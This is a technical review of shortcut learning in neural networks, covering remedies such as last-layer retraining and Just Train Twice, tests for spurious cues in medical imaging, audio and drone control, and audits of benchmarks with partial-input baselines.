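1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze every layer except the last.
3. Collect examples that the network has not seen, with the same number from each group.
4. Train a new last layer on them.

Retraining only the last layer assumes that the network already extracts the core feature but gives it too little weight in that layer. This is often true of pretrained networks. Alavi made a version of Waterbirds with two cues, the background and a watermark, and trained a pretrained ResNet-50 on pictures in which an editing program had randomised both cues. Training the whole network on these pictures gave a worst-group accuracy of 98.2%, and retraining only the last layer gave 95.7%.

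The assumption failed in another of Alavi's experiments. A ResNet-18 was trained from scratch to distinguish cats from dogs, and four artificial cues, such as a coloured border, each agreed with the label 95% of the time. Training the whole network on edited pictures reached 71.3%, but retraining only the last layer reached 19.0%. The network had relied so heavily on the cues that it never learned to represent the animals well.

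The study that supplied the Waterbirds counts reported in 2023 that last-layer retraining helps even when the new examples are as unbalanced as the training set. Hill and colleagues tested this claim by varying the balance of both sets while keeping their sizes constant. They found significant gains only when the new set was better balanced than the training set, and they conclude that the earlier gains came mainly from hidden differences in balance between the two sets. For example, the usual validation set for Waterbirds is better balanced than its training set.

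So the benefit comes from the balanced data, and retraining only the last layer on it takes little compute. A related method, automatic feature reweighting, needs no group labels for the new set. It weights each example in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the first network's probability for the correct label and γ is a constant. Conflicting examples usually have a low p, so they get more weight.

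### Using a first model's mistakes

Just Train Twice (JTT) also looks for conflicting examples among a model's mistakes, but it retrains the whole network. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, describe the procedure:

1. Train a first model in the ordinary way, but stop early.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Make a new training set with several copies of each of these examples and one copy of every other.
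4. Train the final model on the new set.

The first model's training has to stop early because a fully trained model might memorise the conflicting examples and make no mistakes. The reweighting of driving frames described earlier uses a similar idea.

In an invented example, a training set has 1,000 pictures of cows and camels, 50 of them conflicting. The first model misclassifies 40 of the conflicting pictures and 10 of the aligned ones, and the developer includes each misclassified picture 20 times in the second model's training set. That set has 40 × 20 + 10 = 810 conflicting pictures out of 1,950, so their share rises from 5% to 41.5%.

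| Labels | Pictures | Training set | Mistakes | New training set | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | aligned | 950 | 10 | 1,140 | 58.5% |
| All correct | conflicting | 50 | 40 | 810 | 41.5% |
| 40 wrong | aligned, right label | 910 | 10 | 1,100 | 40.6% |
| 40 wrong | aligned, wrong label | 40 | 40 | 800 | 29.5% |
| 40 wrong | conflicting | 50 | 40 | 810 | 29.9% |

The last three rows show how label noise spoils the method. Suppose 40 aligned pictures have the wrong label, such as a cow on grass labelled "camel". The first model answers "cow", so all 40 count as mistakes. Their share grows from 4% to 29.5%, and 42% of the pictures in which animal and background match now have a wrong label. With 30 copies instead of 20, half of them would. With more than 30, the final model would do best on its training set by calling an ordinary cow on grass a camel.

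Learning from Failure (LfF) trains two networks at the same time instead of one after the other. The first uses a loss that makes it concentrate on easy examples:

(1 − p^q)/q

Here p is the probability it gives to the right label, and q is a constant between 0 and 1. Compared with cross-entropy, this multiplies each example's gradient by p^q. With q = 0.7, an example with p = 0.99 keeps almost its full influence, while one with p = 0.05 keeps 12%. The first network therefore becomes even more reliant on the shortcut. The second network uses cross-entropy and gives each example the weight

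log p₁ / (log p₁ + log p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks assign to the right label. An aligned example with p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.7 gets a weight of 0.03. A conflicting one with p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.5 gets 0.81.

Both methods assume that a network learns the shortcut before the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that this assumption has no general theoretical justification yet, although their proof supports it in one setting. In a Waterbirds experiment by Lim and colleagues, the network appeared to learn the true labels faster than the background, which suggests that the order can be hard to establish.

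Across four datasets, JTT raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. It closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. But Liu and colleagues chose the stopping time and the number of copies by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels, so the method used some knowledge of the shortcut.

### Generative classifiers

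An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each label given the input. A generative classifier learns how probable the whole input is given each label, p(x | y), and then applies Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) p(y)

To classify an image, *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* adds noise to it, uses a diffusion model to predict that noise given each possible label, and chooses the label with the lowest average error over several samples of noise. To classify text, it puts each class's marker in turn before the text and uses a language model to find the class whose marker makes the text most probable.

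A generative model that has learned the background still has to model the bird, so aligned examples keep contributing to the gradient. In a test on toxic comments that used the same network design and size for both objectives, worst-group accuracy was 35.7% with the ordinary objective and 61.4% with the generative one.

That gain came with a drop in in-distribution accuracy from 91.4% to 79.8%. The method also assumes that the core feature is the most consistent sign of the label. In a simple linear experiment, the generative classifier did better when the core feature varied little within each class, but worse both in and out of distribution when that variation was four times as large. The diffusion version has to run many times for each picture, which the study says currently takes an impractical amount of computation.

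### Comparing the methods

The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and on the celebrity faces, known as CelebA, in that order.

| | Alavi | Gourabathina and colleagues | *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network at the start | pretrained | pretrained | untrained |
| Group labels | where the method uses them | none | none |
| Ordinary training | 74.1 / 44.8 | 69.1 / 57.6 | 32.2 / 50.5 |
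| Class balancing | – | 76.3 / 69.6 | 31.6 / 68.9 |
| Group DRO | 86.3 / 87.6 | – | – |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.2 / 89.9 | 89.0 / 73.7 | – |
| JTT | 80.6 / 49.8 | 71.2 / 48.3 | 32.9 / 42.1 |
| LfF | – | – | 28.9 / 34.0 |
| Generative classifier | – | – | 79.4 / 69.4 |

Scores from different columns are not comparable. Reported scores for ordinary training on Waterbirds range from 32.2% to 74.1%, a gap larger than most methods' improvement over their own baseline. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reported 51.0% for ordinary training, compared with 72.6% in an earlier publication, partly because the 2026 study used simpler features and a different evaluation set. The generative classifier's 47-point lead on Waterbirds is over an untrained network, and a pretrained network with a new last layer scored higher than either.

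Simple balancing often performs nearly as well as more elaborate methods. On CelebA without pretraining, class balancing was within half a point of the generative classifier. On chest X-rays, Gourabathina and colleagues found that class balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.6%, while the best method tested reached 76.2%. On a sentence-comparison task, ordinary training scored 66.4% and the best method scored 69.7%. Waterbirds is an exception because class balancing leaves most of the dataset's spurious correlation in place.

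Gourabathina and colleagues also propose a method that corrects the last layer only along the directions in which poorly classified examples vary most. It reached 90.1% on Waterbirds and 82.8% on CelebA without group labels.

How a developer selects the final model can matter more than which method they use. JTT's published scores are 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, with settings chosen on a validation set that has group labels. When Gourabathina and colleagues instead chose the settings by worst-class accuracy, the scores were 71.2% and 48.3%. Part of that drop may come from differences between the two implementations.

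Their results on GRACE, a registry of heart patients, avoid this problem because they ran both versions themselves. Using group labels for validation raised JTT's score from 67.2% to 90.2% and automatic feature reweighting's from 52.7% to 87.6%. Ordinary training scored 93.3%, so both methods made performance worse even when validated with group labels.

These results favour starting simply, with a pretrained network, balanced classes and a validation set with group labels. If the network still does badly on examples that conflict with the shortcut, retraining its last layer on a balanced set takes little compute to try.

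### Several shortcuts at once

All these comparisons involve one known cue per dataset, but real pictures often contain several. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built the UrbanCars dataset to study this. The task is to tell city cars from country cars. The background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the label in 95% of the training pictures. The table shows how many percentage points each method fell below its in-distribution accuracy when one or both cues were misleading.

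| Method | Cues with labels | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO | background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| JTT, first model stopped after 1 epoch | none | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
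| JTT, first model stopped after 2 epochs | none | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |

Models trained using group DRO with only background labels relied less on the background but more than twice as much on the object. Labels for both cues reduced reliance on both, but using them could lower accuracy. Subsetting with both sets of labels, for example, left small gaps but reduced in-distribution accuracy to 71.1%, compared with 97.6% for ordinary training.

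JTT's result depended on how long the first model trained. After one epoch, that model's answers matched the background in 82.6% of balanced validation pictures and the object in 60.6%, so its mistakes were mostly on pictures with misleading backgrounds. After two epochs, its answers matched the background and the object about equally often.

Li and colleagues found a similar problem in ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark. Adding a watermark to every test picture lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Changing the texture or background of the training pictures reduced reliance on those cues but increased the bias towards "carton" on watermarked pictures.

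Their remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, alters one cue at a time in the training pictures and trains a separate last layer for each kind of change. Another small classifier estimates which kind of change a new picture shows and weights the layers' outputs accordingly. On UrbanCars, the three losses in accuracy fell to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. The developer has to know every cue in advance but doesn't have to label the cues in each picture.

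Alavi's 2026 study explains when removing one shortcut makes another worse. In its linear model, each feature's influence is the logarithm of its odds of being right. The model classifies a group correctly if the features that point to the right label outweigh those that point to the wrong one.

Suppose the core feature is right 90% of the time, the background 90% and the object 95%, which gives influences of 2.20, 2.20 and 2.94. If only the object misleads, the total is 2.20 + 2.20 − 2.94 = 1.45 after rounding, and the model is right. If the developer randomises the background in training, the model stops using it, so the background no longer offsets the object. The total falls to −0.75 and the model is wrong. If the background and object both mislead, randomising the background raises the total from −2.94 to −0.75, but the model is still wrong.

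Alavi proved that, in this model, removing further cues never lowers worst-group accuracy, although accuracy can fall for particular groups. Waterbirds with a watermark showed the same pattern. Randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomising both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. In a test with eight cues, randomising four lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading, so robustness to some cues did not bring robustness to the rest.

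Training on edited pictures also requires edits that leave the core feature alone. When 5% of the edits swapped in a bird of the other class but kept the old label, worst-group accuracy with a randomised background fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. Automatic editing is still unreliable. With AI-generated edits, worst-group accuracy on the original Waterbirds was 80.0%, compared with 93.5% for exact background swaps. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted AI-generated edits changed the type of background.

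Priming doesn't require a list of cues, provided the key input is clean. The table sets it beside the other methods.

| Method | Knowledge required | Main assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced sampling | Group of each example, or only its class | Rare groups contain enough varied examples | The network memorises the rare examples |
| Group DRO | Group of each example | The list of groups is complete | Small groups overfit; unlisted groups get worse |
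| IRM | Environment of each example | Only the cue's reliability changes between environments | The cue is equally reliable everywhere |
| Last-layer retraining | Groups in a small new set | The network already extracts the core feature | The network never learned that feature |
| JTT and LfF | Groups in a validation set, for tuning | The network learns the shortcut first | Label noise, or several shortcuts |
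| Generative classifier | Nothing about the shortcut | The core feature is the most consistent one | The core feature varies too much; high cost in use |
| Training on edited inputs | Which cues to edit | Edits leave the core feature unchanged | Bad edits, or cues left unedited |
| Priming | Which part of the input matters most | The key input predicts the answer without the shortcut | The key input contains the shortcut |

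## Testing whether a trained model relies on a shortcut

Whichever remedy a developer chooses, someone still has to check whether the finished model relies on a shortcut. The table lists five tests in the order a careful evaluator would run them.

| Test | What it requires | What a bad result shows | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by group | Labels for the suspected cue | The model does worse where the cue is absent or misleading | Reliance on other cues |
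| Test set with a changed cue | New or edited examples with known answers | Performance depends on the cue, if nothing else changed | Cues that the new set still contains |
| Changing one input | A way to edit that input alone | The input influences the answer | Behaviour on other kinds of example |
| New site | Labelled data from elsewhere | Something fails to transfer, possibly a shortcut | Cues that hold at both sites |
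| Search for unknown cues | A search method and a person to judge its output | Candidate cues to test | Cues that the method can't detect or describe |

### Accuracy by group

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a chest drain. A classifier can therefore find many cases by detecting the drain, but this doesn't help with undiagnosed patients. An evaluator can check for this shortcut by comparing the classifier's performance on X-rays with and without a drain.

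Medical studies usually measure a classifier's performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports that one older classifier scored 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. The gap was much smaller, 0.840 against 0.812, for a classifier built on MedCLIP, a model pretrained on chest X-rays and medical reports.

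The smaller gap may partly reflect incorrect group labels. For patients without pneumothorax, the drain labels came from another network. Three of the five images that the researchers examined were labeled "no drain" but showed a drain. Small groups are another problem. In a second dataset, one make of scanner supplied 10,970 test images but only 4 cases of pneumothorax, too few to calculate a margin of error.

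Even a real gap doesn't prove that the model uses the drain, because a lung collapse serious enough to need a drain may be easier to see. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) similarly notes that differences between demographic groups do not by themselves show which cue led to a prediction.

### A test set with a changed cue

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, trained classifiers on recordings in which a target sound always came with a companion sound, such as applause with laughter. They tested each classifier on target clips with and without the companion. The table gives the average of accuracy on target clips and accuracy on all other clips. The last two columns are for control classifiers, whose training clips did not contain the companion.

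| Target and companion | Trained with companion, tested with it | Trained with companion, tested without | Control, tested with companion | Control, tested without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | 0.801 | 0.899 |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | 0.845 | 0.762 |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | 0.813 | 0.807 |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
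| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.821 | 0.856 |

Removing the companion significantly lowered the score in the first four rows, so Bolaños and colleagues conclude that these classifiers had learned the shortcut and the dog classifier had not. The control columns help to estimate how much of each drop is due to the missing companion. The control also scored 0.083 higher on bird clips with wind than on those without, so easier clips may explain almost half of the 0.176 drop in that row. It did equally well on liquid clips with and without speech, so the missing speech probably explains nearly all of the drop in that row.

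The test is clearest when the change can't affect the right answer. The stretched optimisation problems of Tanaka and colleagues, which they call the Rubber Ruler Test, meet this condition for algorithms that use only the order of scores. For these, a prediction model that received only ranks had an R² of 0.66 both before and after stretching. Rank features had come last in the ordinary test, so a developer who trusted it would have rejected the most reliable model. For algorithms that use the scores themselves, stretching also changes which algorithm does better. A drop in R² might then not indicate a shortcut, because the model could simply have failed to follow that change.

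### Swapping the inputs of a drone controller

An intervention changes one input to a trained model and holds the rest fixed. For example, Wen and colleagues replaced a car's past frames with copies of the current frame. A swap test instead takes the replacement from another real example.

Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, used swaps to find out why a drone controller failed. The controller flies a simulated drone through forests by issuing velocity commands. Its inputs include a camera image with depth, the goal's direction, the measured velocity and the last command sent. Lee trained it by behavioral cloning on about 5.5 million frames from an expert program that had access to every tree's position.

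The controller's median error was 0.02 m/s on 5,000 held-out expert frames, but it completed none of 60 missions. It crashed in 51.7% of them and ran out of time in the rest.

The swap test has four steps:

1. Choose two expert frames, A and B. The expert's commands in two such frames differ by a median of 1.13 m/s.
2. Run the controller on frame A and record its command.
3. Replace one input with its value from frame B and run the controller again.
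4. Measure how far the command moved, and how far it now is from the expert's command in frame B.

A controller that ignored the swapped input would not change its command, which would stay about 1.13 m/s from the expert's command in frame B. One that copied the last command exactly would move by about 1.13 m/s and end up about 0.02 m/s away, because that is how much the expert's command typically changes from one frame to the next. The actual medians were:

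| Input swapped | Change in command (m/s) | Distance from expert's command in frame B (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Last command | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Measured velocity | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| Image | 0.01 | – |
| Goal | 0.01 | – |

The controller had learned the copycat shortcut and was mostly repeating the last command, which explains its low error on expert frames.

Lee then trained a controller without the last command as an input. It copied the measured velocity instead. Swapping the velocity moved its output by 1.17 m/s, to within 0.21 m/s of the expert's command in frame B. This controller also completed no missions. An evaluator needs to repeat the test after each attempted fix, because the model may now rely on a different cue.

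Swaps can create combinations that never occur in flight, such as a last command to turn left while the drone is moving right, and a model may respond to these differently from how it normally behaves. A strong effect in a minority of frames may also not show up in the median.

### What DAgger changed

Lee next used DAgger. The expert program supplied the labels and took over when the drone was in danger. After one round, the new controller completed 38 of 180 test missions, or 21.1%. On the 60 missions that both controllers flew, the new controller completed 12 and the original completed none.

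More rounds did not help. A controller trained on two rounds completed 12.8% of missions, and four variants trained on three rounds completed between 11.1% and 15.6%.

The first DAgger controller still copied the last command on expert frames. Swapping that command changed its output by 0.96 m/s, while swapping the image or goal changed it by at most 0.02 m/s. On states the controller had reached itself, swapping the image changed the output by a median of 0.17 m/s, and by at least 1.41 m/s in a tenth of frames. So the controller used the image in flight, which a test on expert frames alone would not have shown.

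It did not use the image well enough. Its median error was 0.49 m/s on those same states, hardly better than the original controller's 0.50 m/s. Its command pointed more than 45° away from the expert's in 24.2% of frames.

One later variant received neither the last command nor the measured velocity, and it no longer copied either. Swapping the image or the goal changed its output by more than 0.4 m/s. But its median error on expert frames rose to 0.31 m/s and it completed only 13.3% of missions, so removing a shortcut does not guarantee that the model learns the task. Another variant gave more weight to frames in which the command changes, as Wen and colleagues had done for driving, but it still copied the last command.

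The largest gain came from a separate safety program that records nearby obstacles and overrides dangerous commands. It raised the first DAgger controller's success rate from 21.1% to 52.2% without retraining. Lee trained each version only once and tested only in simulation, so the small differences between the variants are weak evidence that one is better than another.

### An agent that searched the web for maths answers

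In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied an intervention to a 7-billion-parameter language model that can search the web or run Python code. They trained the model by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions and 500 maths questions. Every factual question, but no maths question, ended with an instruction to put the final answer between "answer" tags, so the instruction became a cue for searching.

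The researchers then gave the model new maths questions, each with and without the cue. Searching doesn't help with these questions, so any increase in searches comes from the cue. The table gives the search rate in percent, first with the cue and then without it. GSM8K consists of school-level problems, and DeepMath is harder.

| Training | DeepMath | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 / 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.0 |
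| Without the cue | 3.9 / 2.4 | 1.9 / 0.1 |
| With the cue | 23.4 / 1.7 | 9.5 / 0.0 |
| With the cue and a penalty for unnecessary tool use | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.0 |

In the last row, a second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and each unnecessary call lowered the reward by 0.5.

A different cue, a label that looked like a web index entry, had a larger effect on GSM8K. It raised the search rate from 0.9% to 40.1% but lowered accuracy only from 84.4% to 83.0%. An evaluator who checked only final answers would probably have missed this shortcut, because the model can search and still answer correctly without using the results.

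The formatting cue's effect depended on how reliable it was in training. When 80% of the examples with the cue were factual questions, the cue still raised searches on DeepMath by 11.7 percentage points. At 70%, it had no effect.

Programming-related cues that appeared on maths questions during training caused few extra Python calls on factual questions. The model had improved at factual questions during training but hardly at maths, so Yang and colleagues suggest that a model can learn a shortcut to a tool only after it has learned to use that tool well. Their suggestion is tentative because they trained one model once in each condition.

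### X-ray models at a new hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the pneumonia model that could tell hospitals apart by a metal token. The researchers trained it on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They then tested it on new images from both places and from a hospital network in Indiana.

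| Test images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 |
| NIH alone | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |
| Mount Sinai and NIH together, ranked by hospital only | 0.861 |

The last row shows that ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, would score 0.861 on the combined test. The model's score fell from 0.931 on that test to 0.815 in Indiana, but it was no higher than 0.815 within either training hospital, where knowing the hospital can't help. Measuring accuracy separately for each hospital would have revealed the problem without testing at a new site.

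A separate network recognised the hospital in 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images, so the cue was available. To test whether models used it, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rate was 5% at both, a model scored 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. Making the cue more predictive raised the score at the original hospitals and lowered it in Indiana, which is strong evidence of a shortcut. The Indiana scores are uncertain because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

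Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained models on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a model and found that it lost half its predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals. Simpler networks lost as much, and the drop remained when they counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, so a difference in labelling did not explain it.

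X-rays carry small markers that show which side of the body is which, and their style differed between the sources. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four had a larger effect than the markers on the negative image, and none did on the positive one.

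DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing at a new hospital can miss a shortcut. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray was taken from the front or the back, at new hospitals as well as old ones. If such a cue is correlated with the disease in both places, a model that relies on it will score just as well at the new hospital.

Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two classifiers on NIH images and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. One classifier's average AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford but rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, on a different set of findings. The rise probably came from better labels, because five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels, while a program had extracted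 the NIH labels from written reports.

At Stanford, the share of oedema cases (fluid in the lungs) that this classifier detected fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, although its AUROC for oedema was still above 0.82. It could still rank patients by how likely they were to have oedema, but the cut-off chosen at NIH no longer suited its scores. An evaluator who looked only at the share of cases detected could have mistaken the effect of a bad cut-off for evidence of a shortcut.

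### Pathology models that encode the medical centre

Newer medical systems often build on a foundation model, a large pretrained network that turns each image into a list of numbers for classifiers to use. In pathology, the images show tissue samples, and differences in staining, scanners and laboratory methods reveal which medical centre an image came from.

A score called the robustness index measures whether images that a model represents with similar numbers tend to share biological features, such as cancer type, or features of the medical centre (*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, 2026). *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten models and found that biology outweighed the centre in only one, by a small margin. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that a classifier could predict the centre with 93% to 99%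 accuracy for all but one model. A later evaluation of 20 models also found that none was fully robust.

A model can encode the medical centre an image came from without relying on it to make predictions. To test for reliance, *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* recommends changing the suspected cue while preserving the clinical content, then checking whether the prediction changes. There is evidence that the encoding does affect predictions. In the study of ten models, mistakes about cancer type came from the influence of images of other cancers from the same centre.

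*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) measured the balance between biology and medical centre for each image separately. For every model that processes small pieces of a slide, the centre outweighed biology in some images, even when biology dominated in the model's typical image. Models in which biology dominated more also lost less performance to shortcuts in later tasks.

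### Heat maps and their limits

A heat map, also called a saliency or attribution map, highlights the parts of an input that most influence a model's answer. One method gradually changes a reference image into the input image and records at each step how fast the output changes with each pixel. A pixel's influence is the average of these rates multiplied by the pixel's total change.

Heat maps can suggest what to test. DeGrave and colleagues' maps highlighted side markers and the corners of X-rays, which led them to the marker swap. But a map shows only where a cue is. If it highlights the lungs, the model may be responding to disease or to a scanner's noise pattern in the same place.

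Some cues are spread across most of an image, so a map of them has no single suspicious spot. Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions and found that, on average, 36 of them were each enough for a network to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

People may also miss a cue they don't suspect. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays with 100% accuracy. Zech and colleagues found out why only after looking through the images by hand. The departments used different makes of scanner, and the hospital stored the emergency images with inverted colours.

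Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heat maps reveal individual mistakes, using 303,768 decisions by each classifier. They made the maps with Grad-CAM, a common method that computes a coarse map from a network's internal features. For the better classifier, the map's brightest point fell on the abnormality in 57.5% of cases, while points that radiologists had marked fell on it in 88.8%.

They then measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and added this measurement to a program that predicted mistakes from the classifier's confidence. This never improved the program's AUROC by more than about 0.01. One classifier made slightly more mistakes at NIH when its maps focused on the chest, but fewer in Hanoi, so adding the maps made the predictions worse in Hanoi. The study examined mistakes rather than unknown shortcuts, but it gives reason to doubt that a doctor will notice an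 error because the map looks wrong.

### Searching for unknown cues

Other methods look for patterns across many examples. DeGrave and colleagues trained a generative network to make COVID-negative X-rays look positive, and vice versa. The network changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also often altered the image borders and added or removed the markers that label left and right. The COVID-19 classifiers reliably changed their answers to match, so the altered features included most of what they relied on.

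Newer methods describe the cues in words. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) asked a model to classify chest X-rays as normal or abnormal, then ranked the visual concepts it used. One of the top concepts, "wiring", covered pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. Their presence shows that a doctor already suspected illness, so they are an obvious shortcut.

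Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024), in *Be Persistent*, examined which neurons in a network tend to respond together. These patterns differed measurably between networks trained on images with planted shortcuts and networks trained on clean images. The method requires networks trained on clean images for comparison, and it doesn't show which shortcut a network relies on.

Bolaños and colleagues built a search for their audio classifiers that needs no access to a network's internals:

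1. Silence or add noise to different parts of a recording and see which parts affect the classifier's answer.
2. Keep roughly the most important tenth and silence the rest.
3. Ask six audio-language models to describe what remains.
4. Have a language model extract five recurring concepts per class from each model's descriptions of 30 recordings.
5. Keep the concepts that at least three of the six models produced.

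The search gave a clear label for the shortcut in three of the four classifiers that had learned one ("Laughter", "Male Speech" and "Speaking"). For the bird classifier it gave only "Continuous Sound", which a person could recognise as wind only by listening to it. The search produced no false positives for the planted cues. It did not return a clock for the dog classifier, which had not learned that shortcut, or a companion sound for any of the five control classifiers.

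For the control applause classifier, the search returned two odd concepts, "Beep" and "Explosion". The researchers think the beep came from background music that the second step had cut into short pieces, and that the audio models misclassified dense applause as an explosion. Five pairs of sounds are too few to establish how often the method would miss a shortcut elsewhere. An evaluator who finds "Laughter" on the list should remove the laughter from some recordings and check whether the classifier still recognises the applause.

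## Checking whether a benchmark can be passed by a shortcut

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Most benchmarks are named after an ability, such as visual question answering or argument comprehension, and people tend to take a high score as evidence of that ability. This inference fails if a model can find the answers in some other way. Auditing the items can reveal the problem before anyone relies on the scores.

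### Rats that smelled the paint

Geirhos and colleagues describe laboratory rats that learned to navigate a maze, apparently by small differences in the colour of its walls. This was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The experimenters eventually found that the rats were telling the paints apart by smell. Once they controlled for smell, the rats' apparent skill with colours disappeared. The story is one researcher's recollection rather than a published experiment, but it shows that a maze with painted walls tests colour vision only if the walls differ in colour alone.

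A network can get a human-like score without solving the task as a human would. Geirhos and colleagues propose not crediting a model with a high-level ability if shortcut learning can adequately explain its score, a rule based on one that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan wrote for animal behaviour in 1903. The rule sets a default and leaves open whether networks have such abilities. Applying it requires measuring how high a score a shortcut could produce.

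### The audit, step by step

The main tool is the partial-input baseline, a model that receives only part of each test item. The auditor leaves out the part that the tested ability is supposed to require.

1. Decide which part of the item a model should need, such as the image or the question, and remove it.
2. Train or prompt a model to answer from what remains.
3. Compare its score with chance.
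4. If the score is clearly above chance, find the cue that makes this possible.
5. Rebuild the items so that the cue no longer predicts the answer, or remove the items it gives away.
6. Run both the partial-input baseline and the full models again.

In the third step, "chance" should mean the best score a model can get without reading the item. If 60% of the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions are "yes", a model that always says "yes" scores 60%, so chance is 60% rather than 50%. The comparison should also allow for luck when the test set is small. On 100 questions with four options each, random guessing scores 25% on average, with a standard error of about 4 points.

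An auditor can list candidate cues and measure how well each one predicts the label. *Shortcut learning in geometric knot classification* (2026) does this for computer-generated knots. For example, if the unknotted curves in a dataset were larger than the knotted ones, a model could classify them by size.

Researchers have long run such checks in natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, several groups showed that a classifier that read only the hypothesis did much better than always giving the most common answer. One group, Gururangan and colleagues, used such a classifier to divide existing test sets into easy and hard items. A year later, McCoy and colleagues published HANS, a test set aimed at models that answer "implies" whenever the two sentences share most of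 their words. For instance, "The dog was chased by the cat" does not imply "The dog chased the cat".

### A worked example: the argument test

The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task consists of short arguments with a missing assumption, called the warrant. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The model has to choose between two warrants: other search engines don't redirect to Google, or all of them do. Only the first supports the claim.

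BERT, a leading language model at the time, reached 77% in its best run, while people without training averaged 79.8%. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) doubted that BERT knew enough about the world to do so well, so they retrained it with parts of each item missing. The table gives its accuracy over 20 runs. Random guessing would give 50%.

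| What BERT received | Original test, median | Original test, best run | Rebalanced test, best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 71.2% | 77.0% | 53.3% |
| Warrants only | 67.5% | 71.2% | 50.2% |
| Reason and warrants | 57.4% | 75.0% | 50.2% |
| Claim and warrants | 50.3% | 73.2% | 51.8% |

With the warrants alone, there is no argument to complete, yet BERT's best run still scored 71.2%. The strongest single-word cue was "not". In the training set, "not" appeared in exactly one of the two warrants in 66% of items, and that warrant was the right one 65% of the time. A rule that chose the warrant with "not", and tossed a coin when the word didn't help, would score

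0.66 × 0.65 + 0.34 × 0.5 = 0.60

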